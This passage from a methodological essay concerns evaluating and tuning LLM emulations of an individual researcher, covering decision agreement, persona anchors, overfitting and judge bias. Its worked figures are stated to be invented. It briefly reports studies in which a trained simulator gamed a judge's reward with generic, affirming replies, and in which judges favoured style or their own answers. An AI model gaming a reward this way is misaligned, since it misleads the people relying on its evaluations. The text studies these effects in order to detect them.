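| Colleague's corpus | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Her emulation | 57 | 12 | 69 |
| The researcher, asked again | 64 | 21 | 85 |

The emulation leads the default model by only three points overall, but on decisions where the researcher's judgement differs from everyone else's, it matches her four times as often as the default model does. Those are the decisions for which someone would consult her emulation rather than another expert or a plain assistant. On the choices she shares with her colleagues, the emulation does worse than the default model.

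One reasonable summary averages the two percentages, giving the two groups equal weight. The no-persona model then scores 50%, the colleague's corpus 51%, the emulation 61% and the researcher herself 81%. Scoring only the departures would be a mistake, because an emulation that had merely become contrarian would do well on them but fail on the shared choices.

Some of her apparent departures from her colleagues will be slips, and she would side with them if asked again, as she does on some of the 30 in the table. It is therefore fairest to count only the departures she repeats. Park and colleagues did something similar when they tested for stereotyping. Their richest simulation agreed with the person more often than with a demographic prediction, by 4 points on all answers and by almost 8 points on answers the person had given both times.

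Retesting the researcher takes more of her time, and a small retest gives only a rough benchmark. If she repeats 40 of 50 answers, her self-agreement is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Dividing an emulation's score of 66% by a self-agreement between 69% and 91% gives a normalised score anywhere from 73% to 96%. It is more honest to report the two raw percentages and the number of questions behind each.

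### When the emulation is steadier than the person

Anchoring is meant to keep an emulation steady, but steadiness doesn't necessarily mean success. Park and colleagues ran their interview-and-survey simulations twice for 200 participants and compared the repeats with the participants' own repeated answers.

| Same answer both times | Simulation | Person, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 95% | 80% |
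| Personality questions | 91% | 58% |
| Economic games | 87% | 53% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because two runs of a program aren't separated by two weeks of new experiences. Consistency also isn't always a fault. If the task is to name her most likely choice, the best strategy is to give the same answer every time, as the example with the 90% preference showed.

But an emulation can also be steady because it has reduced her to a few fixed opinions. An operator should be suspicious if tightening an anchor makes the emulation's answers more consistent without making them match hers more often, or if it is as firm on the questions where she changed her answer as on the rest. A colleague who hears a confident recommendation from it won't learn that she was torn.

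Asking for probabilities helps with this. For the same 200 people, Park and colleagues asked the model how likely each person was to choose each answer. Its probabilities were well calibrated, so answers given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. They scored the forecasts on a scale where 0 is no better than using the whole sample's answer frequencies and 1 is perfect. The richest simulation scored 0.28 and the demographic one 0.03. An emulation that puts 55% on the check and 45% on the larger model shows her indecision, even if its best guess never changes.

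Steady answers are wrong when the circumstances have changed. Zhang and Ma simulated people who had answered surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, and varied the date and the events described in the prompt. The models usually recognised the date, but the date made almost no difference to how well three of the four predicted the answers. DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, stayed between 76.5% and 77.0%. An emulation might likewise miss the researcher's change of mind about releasing her detector's code, and give the same answer whatever date the question states.

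### Will richer interviews or stronger models fix it?

Defenders of digital twins can reply that the mega-study used questionnaires and a model from April 2025. A long interview might capture what multiple-choice answers miss, and a stronger model might make better use of it.

The latest version of Park and colleagues' study is the best evidence for this reply. It compares GPT-4o, from 2024, with Claude Opus 5.5 on the same people and questions.

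| What the model received | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, and the best simulation went from 11 points below that figure to 7 points below. Individuation also improved. With demographics alone, Opus agreed with a no-persona model more often than with the person (75% versus 61%). With the interview and survey, it agreed with the person more often (73% versus 64%), the reverse of the pattern in the mega-study.

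Personal information can clearly make a simulation more like the individual. But Opus, the better model, raised the demographic baseline almost as much as it raised the other scores. Full information scored 12.1 points above demographics with GPT-4o and 12.4 points above with Opus. An operator who upgrades the model and sees decision agreement rise by four points may find that the no-persona baseline rose by four points too.

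Longer interviews also improved accuracy only slightly. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%. Adding survey answers to the full interview raised it by 3.3 points, so a different kind of information helped more than extra length. Zhang and Ma likewise found that answers relevant to the trait being predicted worked nearly as well as the complete set. Even with the richest information, the simulated answers in their study did not reflect the underlying traits in quite the same way as people's answers.

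Neither richer information nor the stronger model improved predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus's average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Hyper-rationality didn't improve either.

A likely reason for the difference is how much information the interview contains about each question. Park and colleagues had Opus search 200 transcripts for the answers. It found the person's answer stated or implied for 41% of the survey questions, but found a basis for inferring the choice in only 5.5% of the games. The mega-study's new questions were probably closer to the games. Even a conventional statistical model with the same personal data, trained on up to 650 other people's answers to the same question, stayed below an average correlation of .29 in that study. A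 better language model has little to work with when the answer isn't in the data. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1.

A stronger model should therefore help most with questions where the emulated researcher's view follows from her writing but takes some reasoning to work out.

Three members of the Park team, whose results are among the more favourable, have a commercial interest in them. They co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, though the team designed the study and collected its data before the company existed. Several researchers worked on both *Twin-2K-500*, which reported encouraging results, and the mega-study, which reported disappointing ones. The main change was that the mega-study tested the twins on new questions and compared them with stronger baselines.

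An emulation that predicts held-out decisions well may still not save the researcher much time. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks measure how well twins predict held-out answers, which doesn't show how much further questioning of real people the twins can replace.

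## Tuning an anchor step by step, with a worked example

An operator who has a set of the researcher's decisions can tune an anchor directly against them. The operator then needs the in-character score only to reject settings where the emulation has clearly lost the persona.

### The procedure

1. List the settings to compare before testing any of them. They might differ in how often the anchor repeats the persona text, or in how many passages it retrieves. Keep the model, its temperature and the session's tasks the same for all of them.
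2. Divide the decisions into a tuning set and a sealed set, and have a colleague keep the sealed set. Decisions from one occasion, such as a round of grant reviews, should all go into the same set.
3. Choose a minimum in-character score, and drop any setting that falls below it late in a session.
4. Rank the surviving settings by decision agreement on the tuning set, whatever their scores.
5. Read the replies where the score and the decision disagree, and fix any general fault they reveal.
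6. Stop after the number of rounds planned at the start, run the chosen setting on the sealed set once, and report that result.

The split is necessary even though the model never trains on the decisions, because the operator uses them to choose an anchor. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the same point about choosing prompts. The prompt that scores best on a set of labelled examples probably did so partly by luck, so its score there is too high, and only separate data can give an unbiased estimate.

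The minimum should come from the researcher's own writing. Suppose a classifier gives her hurried emails an average score of 0.74 and the default assistant's replies 0.35. A minimum of 0.70 then rejects an emulation that is drifting towards the assistant's style but accepts one as plain as her hurried emails. Higher scores stop meaning much once they exceed those of her own writing. If her essays average 0.88, an emulation at 0.93 is rated as more like her than her own essays are, which is the kind of result that led Wang and colleagues to cap their reward.

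When score and decision disagree, the reply has either the right voice and the wrong choice, like answer A, or the reverse, like answer B. A wrong choice in a perfect voice may simply mean that the question left out something she knew, or that the retrieval step missed the relevant essay. The operator can correct faults like these, for every setting at once. But writing her answer to a particular question into the persona text is cheating, because it raises agreement only on the tuning set.

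### Why a minimum score

Persona judges catch gross errors well but rank close calls poorly. Li and colleagues gave judges an easy test, in which the only alternative to the true match was the opposite personality, and a hard test, in which judges had to score the true match above two near misses. GPT-5.4 passed the easy test 97% of the time and the hard one at most 47% of the time. Setting a minimum score uses the judge only to catch gross errors.

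One alternative is to add the in-character score and the agreement with weights, which lets a stronger voice make up for worse decisions. How much it makes up for them depends on the weights and on the scale of each measure. If in-character scores vary by 35 points across settings and agreement varies by 9, a sum with equal weights will mostly reflect the score. Recalibrating the classifier could change which setting ranks first even if every reply stayed the same.

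A weighted sum is still the better choice when voice has value of its own and the operator can say roughly how much. Someone who wants drafts to publish under their own name might accept one more wrong decision in twenty if the text needs no rewriting. A weighted sum also makes sense when there are very few decisions to test on, but score and agreement rose together over the relevant range for earlier anchors tested on many decisions. In that case, the score provides useful evidence of agreement.

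The other alternative is to ignore the score. That is fine if nobody will read the emulation's prose, as when a program only records which of four experiments it picks, and if there are enough decisions, including some where the researcher departs from her colleagues. Otherwise, agreement with her decisions may not reveal that the persona is gone. A default assistant will match her on many of the choices she shares with her colleagues, so an emulation can lose the persona entirely and lose only a few points of agreement. The score can detect this without using up any decisions. It also works after release, on replies for which no decision of hers exists.

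A minimum can reject a setting that produces good decisions in a flat voice. This is a reason to keep the minimum low and apply it to the average of many replies, not to each one.

### Six settings and 240 decisions

All figures in this example are invented. The operator has 360 decisions, more than most researchers could supply, and puts 240 in the tuning set and 120 in the sealed set. The anchor repeats a page of notes on how the researcher chooses experiments, and can also include a list of her favourite phrases. The operator takes these measurements three hours into a session of research tasks.

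| Setting | In-character score | Matches out of 240 | Decision agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No anchor | 0.58 | 129 | 54% |
| 2. Two-sentence reminder every 20 turns | 0.71 | 134 | 56% |
| 3. Notes every 20 turns | 0.79 | 142 | 59% |
| 4. Notes every 10 turns | 0.84 | 146 | 61% |
| 5. Notes and phrases every 10 turns | 0.89 | 137 | 57% |
| 6. Notes and phrases every 3 turns | 0.93 | 125 | 52% |

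A minimum of 0.70 excludes only the unanchored emulation, and setting 4 has the highest agreement of the rest. Tuning by the score alone would have selected setting 6, which does no better than no anchor. Adding score and agreement with equal weights would have selected setting 5.

Is setting 4 really better than setting 6? They get the same result, right or wrong, on 169 of the decisions. Setting 4 alone matches the researcher on 46, and setting 6 alone on 25, so setting 4 leads by 21 decisions, or 8.75 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from question-by-question differences like these. With d as the share of decisions that exactly one setting matches, δ as the lead and n as the number of decisions, it is

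SE = √((d − δ²) / n) = √((0.296 − 0.008) / 240) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 points. The 95% interval for the lead runs from about 2 to 16 points. If the operator had treated the two results as coming from different questions, the standard error would have been 4.5 points and the interval would have reached zero.

Setting 4 leads setting 3 by only four decisions, so the operator can't tell which is better. Picking the wrong one would do little harm, since the two are nearly equal.

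The researcher repeats 85% of her own choices when asked again, so the target for raw agreement is below 100%. Dividing raw agreement by 85% gives a normalised agreement of 72% for setting 4 and 61% for setting 6. This doesn't strengthen the evidence, because the standard error grows in the same proportion.

The operator then reads the 46 replies that setting 6 got wrong and setting 4 got right. In 29 of them, the setting 6 reply recommended a further check and included the phrase "suppose I'm wrong about this", although the researcher had decided to scale up at once. The phrase list seems to have made the simulation treat her usual opinion as a rule. The operator had planned only one round, so the tuning stops here.

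On the sealed set, setting 4 matches 70 of the 120 decisions, or 58%. The fall from 61% doesn't mean that the anchor has got worse. Setting 4 owed part of its lead to luck on the tuning questions, an effect that statisticians call the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for it, which simplifies to

expected overstatement = κe² / √(s² + e²)

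Here e is the random error in one setting's result that the other settings don't share, s is the true spread between settings, and κ is the expected maximum of standard normal draws, which is 1.16 for five settings. If two settings typically differ on 30% of decisions, e is √(0.15/240), or 2.5 points. The five surviving results have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which estimates the formula's denominator. The expected overstatement is therefore about 2 points.

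The observed drop of 2.5 points is close to this, but only by chance. With so few sealed decisions, a drop of 13 points or a rise of 8 would also have been unsurprising. The formula assumes that the settings' true quality varies like random draws, so it is a rough guide for a planned series.

The operator should report setting 4's sealed figure, 58%, with a 95% interval of 49% to 67%. Before opening the sealed set, the operator had also decided to run setting 6 on it. Setting 6 matched 62 decisions, or 52%. Setting 4's lead of almost 7 points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the sealed decisions wouldn't settle the comparison on their own. They do fit the tuning result well after subtracting 2 points from it for luck.

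### Signs that tuning is rewarding mimicry

The operator can most easily check the rate of signature phrases, counting them as Konnelly and colleagues count hedges and questions. If the rate rises above the researcher's own during tuning, the anchor exaggerates her voice.

An explicit limit may fix that. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had models rewrite chat messages in the styles of invented users. Applying a persona's quirks only 25% of the time had no consistent effect on overdone style. Telling the model to use at most two style markers per message worked better.

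Another sign is advice that would fit any question. "I'd want to rule out the boring explanation first" sounds like the researcher but doesn't commit her to anything. To check for this, the operator can shuffle the replies and ask someone to match them to their questions. If the matching gets harder as the score rises, the replies are becoming generic. Wang and colleagues used a judge to score how specific each reply was to the conversation and the user. On chats, their trained simulator scored higher than real people, so a high specificity score doesn't prove that a reply is faithful.

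In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. They rewarded it when a judge found the meaning and information of the real line in its reply. The reward kept rising, but the replies became generic. The model learned to write at great length, repeat earlier turns, affirm everything and put several alternative replies in brackets. When two people compared 100 of its replies with the real lines, they never preferred the model's reply.

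An emulated researcher can do something similar by recommending both the check and the larger run. Requiring it to choose one prevents this. A stronger judge may help too, since the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5.

Gandhi and colleagues also tracked the probability the model assigned to the real lines. The average log-probability, where closer to zero is better, was −3.56 before training and −4.4 afterwards. For a version that reasoned before replying, it fell to −10.2. An operator with access to the model's probabilities can run the same check on samples of the researcher's writing that were withheld from the emulation. If the in-character score rises while her real words become less probable, the tuning is going wrong.

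The gap between score and agreement may also widen late in a session. In the invented example, setting 6 scored 0.93 both at the start and three hours in, but its agreement fell from 62% to 52%. Setting 4's score fell from 0.86 to 0.84, and its agreement from 63% to 61%. The size of the gap means little because the two measures have different scales, but if the gap grows, the anchor is probably preserving her phrases better than her judgement.

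### Rewriting the answers in a neutral style

A more direct check is to remove the voice by having a separate model rewrite every reply in plain prose, keeping the recommendation, the reasons and any conditions. The operator then repeats the comparison that showed a gain. Decision agreement should stay the same, because the recommendations haven't changed. If it changes, style is affecting the judge that matches open-ended replies to options.

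Rewriting the replies may greatly change which one a judge thinks the researcher would endorse. If the judge prefers setting 6 to setting 4 in 70% of pairs before rewriting but only 45% afterwards, setting 6's entire advantage came from its wording.

Research on judging scientific ideas suggests such reversals are a real danger. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took ideas from 600 conference papers and had a model write 15 variants of each. Some variants changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims, while others changed the substance, for example by introducing a logical flaw. The table averages the results for four general-purpose judges.

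| Judging method | Score change from style alone | Stronger substance scores higher | Plain strong idea beats dressed-up weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 0.57 | 50% | 55% |
| Prompt to consider style first | 0.58 | 55% | 57% |
| Notes from a trained style detector | 0.50 | 76% | 90% |

Asking the judges to allow for style barely helped. The trained detector improved their recognition of substance much more than it reduced their sensitivity to style. Ties count as failures in the last two columns, so a score of 50% doesn't mean a judge was guessing. The averages also hide large differences between judges. When scoring directly without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B put the plain strong idea first 94% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B 1% of the time.

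One specialised reviewing model hardly reacted to style in one of the tests, but only because it gave nearly every idea the same score. The operator therefore needs a control, such as a few neutral replies with the recommendation reversed. If the judge scores those the same as the originals, the operator can't conclude anything from its failure to separate two anchors.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. Two people checked 40 of the plain versions in the study by Ji and colleagues and found that 95% kept the idea's substance. Doan and colleagues judged their restyled messages more strictly. Only about three in four kept the original request exactly, though nearly all kept its core. Losing a condition such as "only if the check takes less than a week" could change the researcher's decision, so someone should compare the recommendations before and after rewriting.

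The rewrite should also remove formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judge models strongly preferred answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators.

It is best if the judge doesn't do the rewriting. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied models that favour their own answers even when those answers are wrong. Replacing two words with synonyms reduced this bias. But the bias rose when the judge paraphrased the rival answer so that both were in its style, apparently because the judge then picked whichever answer it agreed with.

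Neutral rewriting can therefore show that a gain came only from voice, because such a gain disappears. A gain that survives may only mean that the judge agrees with the recommendation. To find out whether the researcher would agree, the operator still needs her own decisions.

### How repeated tuning overfits the decision test

Decision agreement is a better target than voice, but an operator can overfit to it too. If someone tests a hundred equally good settings on the same 240 decisions, the highest-scoring one will look about 6 points better than it is. The problem gets worse if the operator reads the errors, edits the persona text and tests again, because each edit fits the text to the quirks of those questions.

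According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), for k settings chosen in advance and n questions, the measured results should be within about √(log k / n) of the truth. If each choice can depend on earlier results, the error can be as large as about √(k / n). With 50 settings and 240 decisions, these formulas give 13 and 46 points. Both figures are pessimistic for settings of a single anchor, because those settings get the same result on most questions and similar models overfit a test set less. Cross-validation doesn't remove the problem, as *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) points out, because it still uses the same data for both choosing and checking.

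Hu and Tang measured this effect by having small models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions and kept the best if it beat the current one on a fixed set of items. With 16 items, the final score on them after many rounds was 13–20 points higher than accuracy on 600 fresh items. With 256 items, close to the 240 decisions in the example, the gap was 1–5 points.

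GEPA, a tool that optimises prompts automatically, had the same problem. When it started from its own best program with 16 validation items, the reported improvement was 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

An operator should usually take the setting that scored best but distrust its score. The alternative is to accept a change only if it clearly beats the current best. *The Ladder* (2015) proposes such a rule for machine-learning competitions, where it helps keep the leaderboard accurate, but it may not lead to better settings. When Hu and Tang required statistical significance before accepting a change, two models ended up 7 and 12 points worse on one task because the rule blocked most of the available improvement.

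A sealed set of items corrects the score fairly well. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 untouched items removed the average bias from a reported gain, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. But the sealed set works only once. If the operator is disappointed by 58% and adjusts the anchor again, the sealed set becomes a second tuning set. The operator can then build a new sealed set from the researcher's later decisions.

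### Tuning with 60 decisions

Many operators will have far fewer than 360 decisions. Suppose an operator has 60, and exactly one of two settings matches the researcher on 30% of them, or 18 decisions. The standard error is then about 7 points, so the test can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. For the result to be statistically significant, one setting would have to match the researcher on at least 14 of those 18 decisions.

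This is still enough to detect severe damage, such as steering that has wrecked the model's reasoning. It can also rule out a large benefit. If the highest-scoring setting trails a gentler one by 9 points, the 95% interval for its true effect runs from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 5. The operator can then say that the extra voice didn't improve decisions much, though not that it did harm. Keeping the stronger anchor would be a mistake, since overdoing the voice is the more likely way to lose fidelity.

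With so few decisions, the best plan is not to tune on them. The operator can choose two settings in advance, such as no anchor and the gentlest anchor that clears the minimum score, and use all 60 decisions once to compare them. Because the decisions played no part in choosing the settings, they are as good as a sealed set. Comparing more settings quickly becomes misleading, because the highest-scoring of five equally good settings would look about 6 points better than it is.

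An operator choosing among several settings can use the decisions more efficiently by splitting them repeatedly. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a frozen shortlist and splits the items at random many times. In each split, one part determines how much weight each candidate gets, and the other measures how well the weighted choice does. The average over all the splits estimates how well this way of choosing performs, not how good any one setting is. The method's guarantees apply to large samples and require items that weren't used to produce the shortlist.

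Adding questions would take more of the researcher's time, but the emulation can answer the existing ones again. Miller recommends averaging several answers to each question, which reduces noise from the model's randomness. If the emulation repeats 90% of its choices, averaging can remove at most about a third of the variance in the comparison, which would lower the detectable difference from 20 points to about 16. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute because it changes the behaviour under test.

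Small samples also need different error bars. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The choice makes little difference for 36 matches out of 60, but it matters more for the few decisions on which the researcher departs from her colleagues. If there are 12 of these and the emulation matches them all, the standard formula gives 100% with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 100%.
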